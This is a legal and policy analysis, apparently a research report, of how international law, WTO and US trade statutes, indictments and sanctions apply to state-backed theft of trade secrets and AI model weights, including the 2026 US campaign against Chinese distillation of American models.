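In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who was representing Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia, and took documents and data. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice for urgent relief, and in March 2014 the court ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. The court found it "plausible" that Timor-Leste had a right to keep those communications confidential, and said this right might come from the equality of sovereign states.

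Buchan infers that a state's information is protected wherever it is, and that taking it can be an unlawful intervention even if the taker puts no pressure on anyone. The second inference goes too far, because the court based the possible right on the equality of states rather than the rule against intervention.

The order is a weak precedent for corporate secrets in any case. It was provisional, and the court said it did not yet have to decide whether the right existed. It never decided, because Australia returned the material in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case. The papers also belonged to a government that needed them for a legal dispute with the state that took them. Two states are hardly equal before a tribunal if one can read the other's legal advice, but an AI company is not a state, so its rivalry with a foreign government does not raise that problem. The United States could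 use the precedent more easily for a model that its own armed forces had trained.

### Hackers who are not officials

Even if international law forbids states to steal weights, the victim has to show that a state was responsible for the theft. A state is responsible for its soldiers and intelligence officers, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for private hackers if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their actions as its own.

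The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in the Nicaragua case. The United States had paid, trained and equipped the rebels and helped choose their targets, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred.

A contractor that stole weights on the orders of China's Ministry of State Security would meet this test. A Chinese AI company that broke into an American competitor on its own initiative would not, even if officials knew and did nothing. The American advisory of September 2026 claims that Chinese firms distilled models "likely" with the government's awareness, but awareness alone would not be enough. An army hacker who moonlights for a company is harder to classify, since it may be unclear whether he was acting as an officer or as a private person.

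States may also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. Most NATO members consider this duty binding in cyberspace, but the United States and Britain do not, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. The duty seems to apply when officials ignore hacking by a company in their country. But the victim's state would first have to show that copying the weights violated its rights, which is disputed.

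### What governments say the law is

By mid-2024 more than 30 states had published their views on how international law applies to hacking, but most did not say whether spying is legal. Austria has gone furthest on spying against companies. Its 2024 statement says that "industrial cyber espionage against corporations" may violate sovereignty, according to Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. Just Security notes that Austria does not explain why hacking a chipmaker would be unlawful if other intrusions that cause no damage are lawful.

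Other governments hold broader views that would cover companies, though they don't mention companies specifically. In February 2024 the African Union, on behalf of its 55 members, called any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory unlawful. Terry reports that France and Iran also reject the requirement that an intrusion cause damage to be unlawful. China holds that no state should engage in espionage by computer, including the theft of "important data". A Chinese agency that hacked an American company and copied its model weights would therefore appear to be breaking the law as China describes it.

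The United States, Canada and New Zealand take the opposite view, that international law does not prohibit spying that only collects information. In a statement that CCDCOE reproduces, the United States says that remote operations against computers in another country are not in themselves a violation. This view protects American operations such as the NSA's intrusion into Huawei, but it also means Washington would struggle to call the remote theft of OpenAI's weights illegal. Even if Washington changed its view, China could invoke the disputed "clean hands" doctrine, under which a state can't complain of conduct it engages in itself. Terry's *Don't Do as I Do* raises this problem for American complaints about Russian and Chinese hacking.

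By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had stated a position, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. ComplexDiscovery reports that most would probably treat an operation with substantial harmful effects as a breach of sovereignty, treat one with negligible effects as lawful, and judge anything in between by its scale and severity. Stealing a model's weights is hard to classify this way because it barely affects the server but could cost the company billions of dollars.

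None of these positions makes stealing for companies worse in law than stealing for the state. Only the political pledges do.

### Whether the pledges could become law

A political promise can turn into customary law if enough states keep it and come to believe that they are legally bound. The practice has to be widespread and nearly uniform, and the record since 2015 falls well short of that. Chinese hackers were stealing from companies again by 2018, and countries outside the G20 never joined the group's pledge. Governments accused of commercial theft usually deny it rather than claim a right to steal, which helps the case for a customary rule.

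Evidence that states believe they have a legal duty is weaker. The G20 said only what states "should" do. A UN expert group that listed norms for cyberspace in July 2015 left out commercial theft. When Britain accused China over APT10 in 2018, it said the hacking went against China's commitments but did not call it illegal.

American policy also suggests that no legal ban exists. In 2011 the United States said it wanted to help build an international environment that "recognizes such acts as unlawful", so it probably did not think one existed yet. Its own restraint rests on an order that any president can revoke. The legal scholar Rascoff calls it a "self-imposed constraint", which describes a policy rather than a legal duty. CCDCOE reports a prevailing opinion that no customary ban on economic cyber espionage has formed, and the evidence supports this.

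The International Court of Justice pays particular attention to the states that a rule affects most when it decides whether the rule is customary law. For AI models, those states are the United States and China. If Washington adopted David Cohen's proposal and openly stole secrets for American companies, a customary ban would become very unlikely.

### What would change the answer

The most important change would be for the United States to say that hacking into a company's servers violates sovereignty, because its current view accounts for much of the disagreement. That position would also make its own intrusions into Chinese companies unlawful, even if it condemned only commercial theft, because the sovereignty rule does not depend on the intruder's motive. To ban only commercial theft, it would have to persuade other states to accept the 2015 distinction as law.

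States could write that distinction into a treaty. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* suggests a global treaty on the subject as a promising approach, but there is little demand for one. No NATO member has called for a new treaty on cyber operations in its published position.

A court could settle whether an intrusion has to cause damage to be unlawful. The International Court of Justice can rule only on disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without their consent. The opinion would not be binding, but it would carry far more weight than the views of the Tallinn experts.

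Many more governments would call a theft unlawful under existing rules if the hackers also deleted the original weights or disabled the computers used for training. A state that only wants a copy has good reason to avoid doing either.

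## What trade law can do about state theft of trade secrets

Trade law explicitly protects trade secrets, unlike the general rules on sovereignty and intervention. But the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which both the United States and China belong, has never ruled on a complaint that one government hacked another country's companies. The United States has instead relied on two of its own statutes, which let it tax or exclude foreign goods but work better for steel than for software.

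### What Article 39 requires

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, binds all WTO members. Effron writes in *Secrets and Spies* that TRIPS was the first international treaty to require protection of trade secrets.

Article 39 of the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* requires WTO members to let companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". The article uses the usual definition of a trade secret, so unpublished model weights qualify. A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples of dishonest practices. The footnote also covers anyone who acquires a secret knowing that it came from such a breach, or who is grossly negligent in not knowing. A Chinese AI company that received stolen weights from an intelligence service could therefore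 be liable even if it did no hacking itself.

Article 39 requires governments to give owners of trade secrets a way to sue. If a government fails to do so, only another government can complain to the WTO.

### Why a complaint about hacking is hard to win

The main obstacle to a trade case is territorial. Arms Control Law's *Why the WTO is not an Appropriate Venue* (2013) argues that TRIPS governs how a member treats foreign companies' intellectual property on its own soil. On this reading, China would break the agreement if its officials took a foreign carmaker's secrets from its factory in China and gave them to a Chinese competitor, but not if they copied the same files from the carmaker's headquarters in Detroit. The American Society of International Law (2013) said that no WTO member had shown interest in bringing a claim, partly because one would be difficult to frame. Malawer (2015),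 in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, wanted the United States to litigate anyway, but accepted that it would need a creative reading of TRIPS.

A ruling in July 2025 made such a reading more plausible. Chinese courts had barred owners of certain telecommunications patents from suing in other countries, under threat of daily fines. The European Union complained to the WTO, where a panel largely sided with China, holding that a member has to implement TRIPS only within its own legal system. Arbitrators reversed this on appeal (Oke 2025, *China – Enforcement of IP Rights*). They held that members must apply TRIPS at home "without frustrating the functioning of the systems of protection" in other members' territories (quoted on the blog Conflict of Laws).

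An American lawyer could argue that a government frustrates American protection of trade secrets when it copies weights from a server in Virginia. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese orders kept patent owners out of foreign courts, whereas a theft leaves the courts open, even if the victim can't reach anyone to sue. The arbitrators also relied on an article about patents, not on Article 39. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the arbitrators had already gone beyond the text. It warns that their ruling could let members complain about measures that break no rule but reduce the benefits they expected, and says TRIPS excludes such complaints.

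Proof would be difficult too. The arbitrators accepted that an unwritten Chinese policy existed, so a government's policy can be challenged at the WTO even if it isn't written down. But the EU could cite five court decisions as evidence of that policy. A complaint about hacking would depend on intelligence about who ordered the intrusion and who received the files, and the United States would have to show that intelligence to China as well as to the panel.

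China could also invoke the security exception in Article 73, which lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The exception also lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations".

The security exception has limits, which a WTO panel applied in a 2020 TRIPS dispute. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar and not prosecuted a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari company's sports channels. The panel accepted the exception for Saudi measures that kept the company from hiring local lawyers, but not for the failure to prosecute, which it found too remote from any security interest. On that reasoning, China might excuse using a stolen model in a fighter aircraft during a crisis, but would have more trouble excusing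 its use in a shopping app.

Even if the United States won a WTO case against China, China could block the ruling by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, and a panel ruling under appeal has no legal effect. China and the EU avoided this problem by using an interim arrangement for appeals. According to World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China IPR Dispute*, China belongs to the arrangement and the United States does not.

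### Section 301 and the 2018 tariffs

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 avoids most of these obstacles. It lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), under the president's direction, retaliate against foreign practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce. The practice need not break a treaty, and USTR judges the evidence itself.

In its 2018 findings on China, USTR objected to forced technology transfer, unfair licensing terms and state-funded takeovers as well as hacking. The United States first responded with a 25% tariff on goods worth about $34 billion a year. It eventually imposed four rounds of tariffs, at rates from 7.5% to 25%, on about $370 billion of imports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). China retaliated with tariffs on $110 billion of American trade. Most of the American tariffs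 are still in place, and Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports that USTR has continued those on about $50 billion of goods at the request of American businesses.

Tariffs are poorly suited to punishing theft. They raise the price of goods from companies that stole nothing, and American importers pay them. The United States also imposed the 2018 tariffs over four complaints, so China could not have expected to get them lifted by ending the hacking alone.

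In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled against two of the four rounds of tariffs, covering $34 billion and $200 billion of goods, because they applied only to China and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised WTO members. The United States had defended the tariffs as necessary to protect public morals, arguing that theft and coercion offend American standards of right and wrong. The panel accepted that such standards could count as public morals, but found that the United States had not explained how taxing these products protected them. It did not decide whether China had stolen anything. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which it had already disabled, so the ruling has had no legal effect.

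The United States could also have asked the WTO to rule on the hacking, but its March 2018 complaint about Chinese licensing rules left hacking out. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts thought China's practices were too pervasive for the WTO to resolve case by case, and that some of those practices fell in gray areas of WTO rules or outside them.

In July 2026, American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with trade restrictions, among other measures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). USTR does not appear to have opened a Section 301 case on AI theft. A new case could endanger the two countries' trade truce, which they have extended to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). In November, USTR (2026) made Section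 301 findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity.

### The Phase One articles

The tariffs did produce written promises about trade secrets. In the Phase One deal of January 2020, China agreed to treat "electronic intrusions" as misappropriation, along with unauthorized disclosure by officials and third parties. It also agreed to make cases easier for victims to prove. If the owner shows that the accused company had an opportunity to obtain the secret and used materially the same information, the company has to show that it did not steal the secret.

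China had already put both rules into its unfair competition law in April 2019, so the Phase One deal mainly made it harder for China to abandon them. Both rules cover what Chinese courts must do, and China did not promise in the deal that its own agencies would stop hacking.

Phase One has no judge, so the two sides have 90 days to settle a complaint themselves, after which either may take "proportionate" action. There is no public sign that the United States has used this procedure for a trade secret. In October 2025 it turned to Section 301 again, in USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), which alleges that China appears to have broken its Phase One promises, including those on intellectual property. The notice doesn't describe a single stolen secret, and gives far more detail on China's failure to buy American goods. Baker Botts' *USTR initiates Section 301 investigation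 into China's implementation of Phase One* (2025) points out that it doesn't mention the deal's dispute procedure either.

The broken-promise argument still has a legal advantage for USTR. If USTR finds that a country is denying American rights under a trade agreement, the statute says it "shall" act, subject to the president's direction. USTR was still pursuing the case in February 2026, when China's commerce ministry rejected the allegation and told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). USTR does not appear to have announced a result since.

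### Section 337, TianRui and U.S. Steel

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 is more targeted. It lets a company ask the US International Trade Commission (ITC) to block imports of a competitor's goods if they result from unfair acts, including trade secret theft.

Amsted, an American maker of railway wheels, used trade law to get the US International Trade Commission (ITC) to ban imports of wheels made with its secret casting process. Amsted had licensed the process to a Chinese foundry called Datong. In 2005 another Chinese manufacturer, TianRui, tried and failed to get a licence, then hired nine of Datong's employees. After a ten-day hearing, an ITC judge found that TianRui had taken 128 trade secrets. Some of TianRui's specifications contained the same typing errors as Datong's confidential documents, and TianRui's own expert admitted that its foundry used the process, arguing only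 that the process wasn't secret.

TianRui appealed, arguing that everything had happened in China. A federal appeals court upheld the ban because Section 337 concerns importing, and the wheels were entering the United States, according to the 2011 opinion reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Amsted no longer used the process at home, but the court found this didn't matter because the imports still threatened its American business.

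U.S. Steel tried the same approach over an alleged state hack. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *Following U.S. Steel move, analysts assess state of trade-secret theft tools*, the company alleged that the Chinese government had stolen confidential production information from its computers in 2011 and that Baosteel, a state-owned steelmaker, had then used it. The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) opened the case in June 2016. Eight months later, U.S. Steel withdrew the trade secret claim but continued with two others. The ITC's *Notice of Commission Decision Not to Review an Initial Determination* (2017) records that Baosteel did not object and that the two companies had made no agreement.

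U.S. Steel complained in *United States Steel Corporation Announces Action On Section 337 Case* (2017) that the "unbearable burden" of responding to a state's hackers falls on the corporate victim. The company already had more official help than most victims, because American prosecutors had named it in 2014 as a target of the five indicted soldiers. But an indictment for hacking does not show what a steelmaker did with the files. Amsted could trace its secrets through nine people who had changed jobs, while U.S. Steel had to connect a hacker to the Chinese state, the state to Baosteel, and the stolen files to the steel that Baosteel sold.

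U.S. Steel withdrew its claim before the ITC ruled on it and kept the right to file again, so the withdrawal does not establish that Section 337 excludes state hacking.

### A service built on stolen weights

Suppose Chinese intelligence copies an American company's model weights and gives them to a Chinese developer. The developer sells access to the model over the internet from servers in China and posts the weights for anyone to download for free.

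Section 337 would not apply to either product, because it covers only imported "articles". In 2015 the same appeals court considered the case of a company that had dental models designed on computers in Pakistan, then used the files in Texas to make teeth aligners. The court held that "articles" "does not cover electronically transmitted digital data" (quoted in the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*). Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*, conclude that the ITC generally has no authority over AI delivered electronically.

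The ITC could still ban hardware, such as a phone, robot or server, that arrived with the stolen model installed, and Fues and Garg expect many cases about devices that contain AI. But a manufacturer might avoid a ban by shipping the device without the model and letting the buyer download it afterwards. Sterne Kessler's *Federal Circuit panel decision 2-1 reverses U.S. International Trade Commission determination* (2015) warned of this kind of evasion soon after the ruling.

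The government could use Section 301 against the paid service, because the statute allows fees and restrictions on foreign services as well as tariffs on goods. It used only tariffs in the 2018 case, but in 2025 USTR asked for comments on restricting Chinese services. A fee would not affect the free download, so the government would have to retaliate against some other Chinese product. Neither statute would stop the developer from serving customers in Brazil or Indonesia.

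TRIPS helps more in those countries, because every WTO member must let the owner of a secret sue. In Brazil, the American company could sue a local distributor that knew the weights were stolen. It could also sue the developer in China, where the Phase One rule on proof might help.

The download would make the theft easier to prove, because anyone can compare downloadable weights with the originals, whereas a customer of the paid service sees only the model's answers. But it would also make the theft harder to remedy. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy that Article 39 requires, and although a court could order the developer to pay damages or take down the file, it couldn't recover the copies. People who downloaded the model without reason to suspect a theft would probably have done nothing wrong.

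### A case that would test the law

The best test of Section 337 would be an imported device. If a Chinese robot arrived in the United States with an American company's weights inside, the company could examine the weights and might not need to prove who had broken into its network. The ITC could instead ask whether the manufacturer knew, or should have known, that it was using someone else's trade secret.

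At the WTO, the EU is better placed than the United States to bring a test case, because it and China both accept the interim arrangement for appeals. If a Chinese company sold a model with a French developer's weights, the developer sued in China with good evidence, and the courts refused to hear the case, the EU could make two claims. It could claim that China had failed to protect a trade secret on its own territory, which is an ordinary Article 39 complaint and would not require proof of who did the hacking. It could also claim that Chinese intelligence had frustrated the protection of trade secrets in France by stealing the weights there. Only the second claim would settle whether TRIPS covers spying abroad, and a panel that upheld the first might decline to decide it. The panel in the patent dispute similarly declined to rule separately on the five Chinese court orders, because it thought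 further findings would not help resolve the dispute.

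## Whether naming, prosecuting and sanctioning thieves deters them

A government that can't take a thief to an international court can publish the thief's name, bring charges under its own criminal law, or freeze the thief's assets. The United States has tried all three against people and companies accused of stealing secrets for China. The measures have interrupted some thefts and put a few people in prison, but there is much less evidence that they have persuaded anyone to stop stealing.

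### How the penalties are supposed to work

Publishing the details of an intrusion lets companies search for and block the tools and servers the hackers used, so the group has to build new ones. Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in February 2013 and saw it take about five months to return to regular hacking. Accusing a government by name also lets other victims join the accusation, and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a complaint from ten countries than one from Washington.

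China does not extradite its citizens, so a person named in an indictment is safe if he stays there, but he risks arrest in any country that has an extradition treaty with the United States. That risk matters little to a soldier whose superiors already control his travel, but more to a contractor who takes holidays abroad or an engineer who hopes to work in California.

Sanctions can reach the companies that profit from theft. If a Chinese carmaker lost its American banks and customers for using a stolen battery design, the next carmaker offered a stolen design might refuse it. The threat is strongest against companies that do a lot of business abroad and weak against a start-up that sells only in China.

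How well these penalties deter theft depends on how likely the thief thinks they are. Suppose a stolen training method would save a laboratory $100 million and sanctions would cost it $500 million. If the laboratory sees a one in ten chance of sanctions, the expected cost is $50 million and the theft is still profitable. The chance would have to exceed one in five to make the theft a losing bet. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, which is discouraging because hackers who work for a state are seldom caught.

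### Officers and contractors

The 2014 indictment charged five officers of Unit 61398 with 31 counts, including computer fraud, identity theft, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The alleged victims were five companies and a steelworkers' union. In one episode, an officer took Westinghouse's designs for nuclear plant pipes while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Prosecutors described several state-owned firms that stood to gain but charged none of them. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest, and none of the five officers has been arrested.

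In December 2018 US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of APT10, with conspiracy to hack computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and identity theft. Prosecutors linked them to a Tianjin company that worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and said the group had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan issued statements supporting the accusation. In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first sanctions for hacking, on targets that included Zhang and the Tianjin company. The indictment therefore helped to recruit allies, but the EU acted six years after the date prosecutors gave for the start of the campaign, and neither defendant has been arrested.

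American prosecutors have occasionally caught a Chinese intelligence officer. Xu Yanjun of the Ministry of State Security, who wanted GE Aviation's jet engine secrets, travelled to Belgium in April 2018 to meet one of the company's engineers. Belgium arrested him and extradited him to the United States. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, but President Biden released him two years later in a prisoner exchange. His case shows that officers who recruit spies in person risk arrest when they travel. It also suggests that Beijing will work to bring its officers home, which makes the threat of a long sentence less of a deterrent.

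### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding lived in the United States, so prosecutors could easily reach him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Some of the chip designs he took were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

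In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets to benefit China. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the seven trade secret counts. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

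Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction on the rest (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

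So far, prosecutors have proved that Ding, an engineer, stole AI secrets, but not that he did it for the Chinese government. His case probably deters other engineers a little, since he lost his career as well as his freedom. But a year in prison is a light penalty for stealing secrets that might launch a company. The judge's description also suggests that Ding was easier to catch than a careful insider backed by an intelligence service would be.

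### Sanctions

Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed in April 2015, lets the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners responsible for certain serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. It also covers companies abroad that knowingly use secrets stolen by hacking. Obama held it in reserve before the 2015 summit, and the Treasury first used it in December 2016, mainly against Russians accused of interfering in the American election.

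The order does not cover a spy who walks out with a document. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023, covers significant thefts of American trade secrets by any method if they threaten national security or the economy. It applies to foreigners who carry out a theft or knowingly benefit from one, and the government does not have to show that a foreign state was involved. The president must impose at least five of the act's penalties on any company he lists. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that such a law is appealing because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or beneficiaries are overseas.

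The government did not use the law for three years. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero buys and resells methods of breaking into software, and advertises that the Russian government is a customer. Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen eight zero-day exploits from the American defence contractor he worked for, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The Stack reports that the tools were for the exclusive use of the United States and its closest intelligence partners, and that Williams was sentenced to seven years in prison on the day of the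 sanctions.

The Treasury also listed Zelenyuk, his company and several associates under Executive Order 13694, according to Baker McKenzie. Reuters (2026) reported that the two measures together covered four people and three companies. The case was important for national security, but it was far from commercial espionage as the 2015 understanding defines it, because the tools were made for spies and nobody accused Zelenyuk of helping a Russian manufacturer beat an American one.

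The second use of the law concerned AI. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding: his start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, an incubator that gave the start-up seed money in return for a stake; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said that Ding had told people his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure, and that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it. China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

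The sanctions freeze the entities' property under American jurisdiction and ban nearly all transactions with them. They also restrict large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog's reprint of the Treasury notice. Penalising investors is promising because a fund that might lose access to American banks has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But two of the listed entities are MiraclePlus funds in Chinese currency, which probably need American banks less than dollar funds do. The ban also exempts imported goods, so these sanctions would not keep out a device built with the stolen technology.

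The State Department acted two months after the judge rejected the espionage counts. It could act because the 2023 law does not require a link to a foreign government and sanctions do not require a trial. That makes sanctions much easier to impose than a criminal sentence, but it means nobody has tested the evidence against MiraclePlus in court.

### The campaign against distillation

The American campaign against distillation began with companies' complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic the same month accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

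On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He named no companies in the memo, but promised to share information with American developers, help them work together, and "explore a range of measures" against the culprits. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

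On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also disputes DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

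The agencies also suggested that American developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If this works, it makes the stolen data worth less, whether or not anyone is punished. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and they grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The report is only partly independent evidence, because it drew on the September advisory. The companies that supplied documents, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding firm Anysphere, could say more about why Americans use Chinese models than about how Chinese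 laboratories train them. The committees also had classified briefings, which outsiders can't assess.

There is fairly strong public evidence that Chinese operators used false accounts and proxies on a large scale. Several American developers reported similar methods, and the agencies describe the routes in detail. The evidence about how much this helped is weaker. Just Security wrote in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The agencies have since published a conclusion on that question, but no data that others could check. They claim only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity.

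The accusations have so far had few consequences for the accused. By early December 2026 the United States had not publicly sanctioned any of the six companies for distillation. The Commerce Department had added one of them, Z.AI (also called Zhipu), to its Entity List in January 2025, restricting exports of American technology to it, but did so over the company's military links. The agencies allege that Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models by the middle of 2026, so the listing evidently did not deter it. The listing may even have weakened the threat of further penalties, since Z.AI had less American business left to lose.

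The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April, would make penalties more likely. The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the firms that supply them with false accounts, and would then publish a list. Officials would vote on whether to add those companies to the Entity List, and the president could decide whether to freeze their property. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the president bargain, holding back if a laboratory stops and makes commitments that can be verified.

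Discretion also lets the president withhold sanctions for other reasons. Full sanctions would hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open models, as Just Security acknowledges, and could upset the trade truce with Beijing. A Chinese laboratory can see both risks and may reasonably doubt the threat. Distilling American models may also be growing more valuable. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation they distil, just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research.

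### Whether the indictments failed

Days after the APT10 charges, Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Lawfare, 2018) that the strategy had failed. They pointed out that the Justice Department had been charging Chinese hackers for more than four years, that hardly any had appeared in court, and that by the government's own account the theft continued. They also worried that the charges made the United States look weak, because each one publicized China's theft from American companies and showed that Washington had little response beyond further indictments.

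Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer defend the charges in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), though they do not claim that charges alone will stop a state. They argue that indictments are useful for more than deterrence: they make accusations more credible because prosecutors work to a criminal standard of evidence, they show which conduct the United States considers unacceptable, and they support other measures such as sanctions and diplomacy.

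Later events support part of this defence. The EU sanctioned one of the men charged over APT10, and the October sanctions grew out of the investigation of Ding. But neither case shows that anyone stole less as a result. Judging indictments by so many purposes is also risky, because almost any indictment will then achieve at least one of them. A company that wants to keep its model weights cares mainly about whether the thefts stop, and on that question Goldsmith and Williams make the stronger argument about hackers who never leave China.

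Their conclusion is less convincing for 2014, when Chinese hacking began to fall, even if Xi's anti-corruption campaign explains much of that. The officers' indictment also made the later threat of sanctions more believable, because it showed Washington was willing to anger Beijing over commercial theft. The United States did not accompany the APT10 charges with a comparable threat of sanctions against the companies that benefited.

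A country that indicts foreign hackers can also have its own hackers accused in return. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin announced that they were seeking three people they accused of hacking for the NSA. An American intelligence officer named in such a notice also has to be careful about travel, and the United States has many hackers who could be named.

### What would show that a penalty worked

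Deterrence is hard to measure because thefts that never happen cannot be counted. The number of indictments is an unreliable measure because it rises both when thieves are more active and when investigators improve. Penalties also tend to coincide with other changes, as the indictment, the sanctions threat and Xi's purge did in 2014 and 2015, so their effects are hard to separate. And a group that goes quiet after exposure may only be replacing its tools, as Unit 61398 apparently was in 2013.

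Deterrence is easier to test for distillation than for hacking, because American developers keep records of every request. They could count the suspicious traffic from each Chinese laboratory before and after the February accusations, the April memo and the September advisory. If naming deters, traffic from the named companies should fall more than traffic from similar unnamed ones. If both fell equally, better blocking would be the likelier cause. The developers would have to search the old and new records with the same detection methods, since a named company may hide its traffic better.

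The published figures can't support such a comparison. Anthropic's summer count for operators linked to Alibaba was more than nine times its February count for the three laboratories it accused then. The increase is not encouraging, but it might reflect a different culprit or better detection. A proper study would need records from several developers, and Just Security reports that uncertainty over antitrust law has kept them from sharing much.

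For sanctions, researchers could check whether Chinese investors began to question founders about the origins of their technology after October 2026, and whether MiraclePlus had more trouble raising money than similar incubators. The most direct evidence would be a record of a laboratory's managers deciding against a theft because of the penalty. American intelligence agencies may already have such a record, but publishing it would reveal to the laboratory that they were listening.

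## Whether stealing a frontier model is commercial or security espionage

The 2015 understanding covers a theft only if the thief intends to give companies a competitive advantage. That intent is much harder to judge for a frontier model than for the pipe designs hackers took from Westinghouse, which are of little use to anyone who does not build nuclear plants. The model's weights are a business asset because the company that owns them sells access to the model. But an intelligence service with a copy could also use it to find flaws in software, help an army plan operations, or learn what a rival country can do.

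### One theft, four uses

If Chinese intelligence hacked into an American AI company and copied a model's unpublished weights, that would be cyber-enabled theft of confidential business information. Whether the 2015 wording prohibits it would then depend only on the intelligence service's intent.

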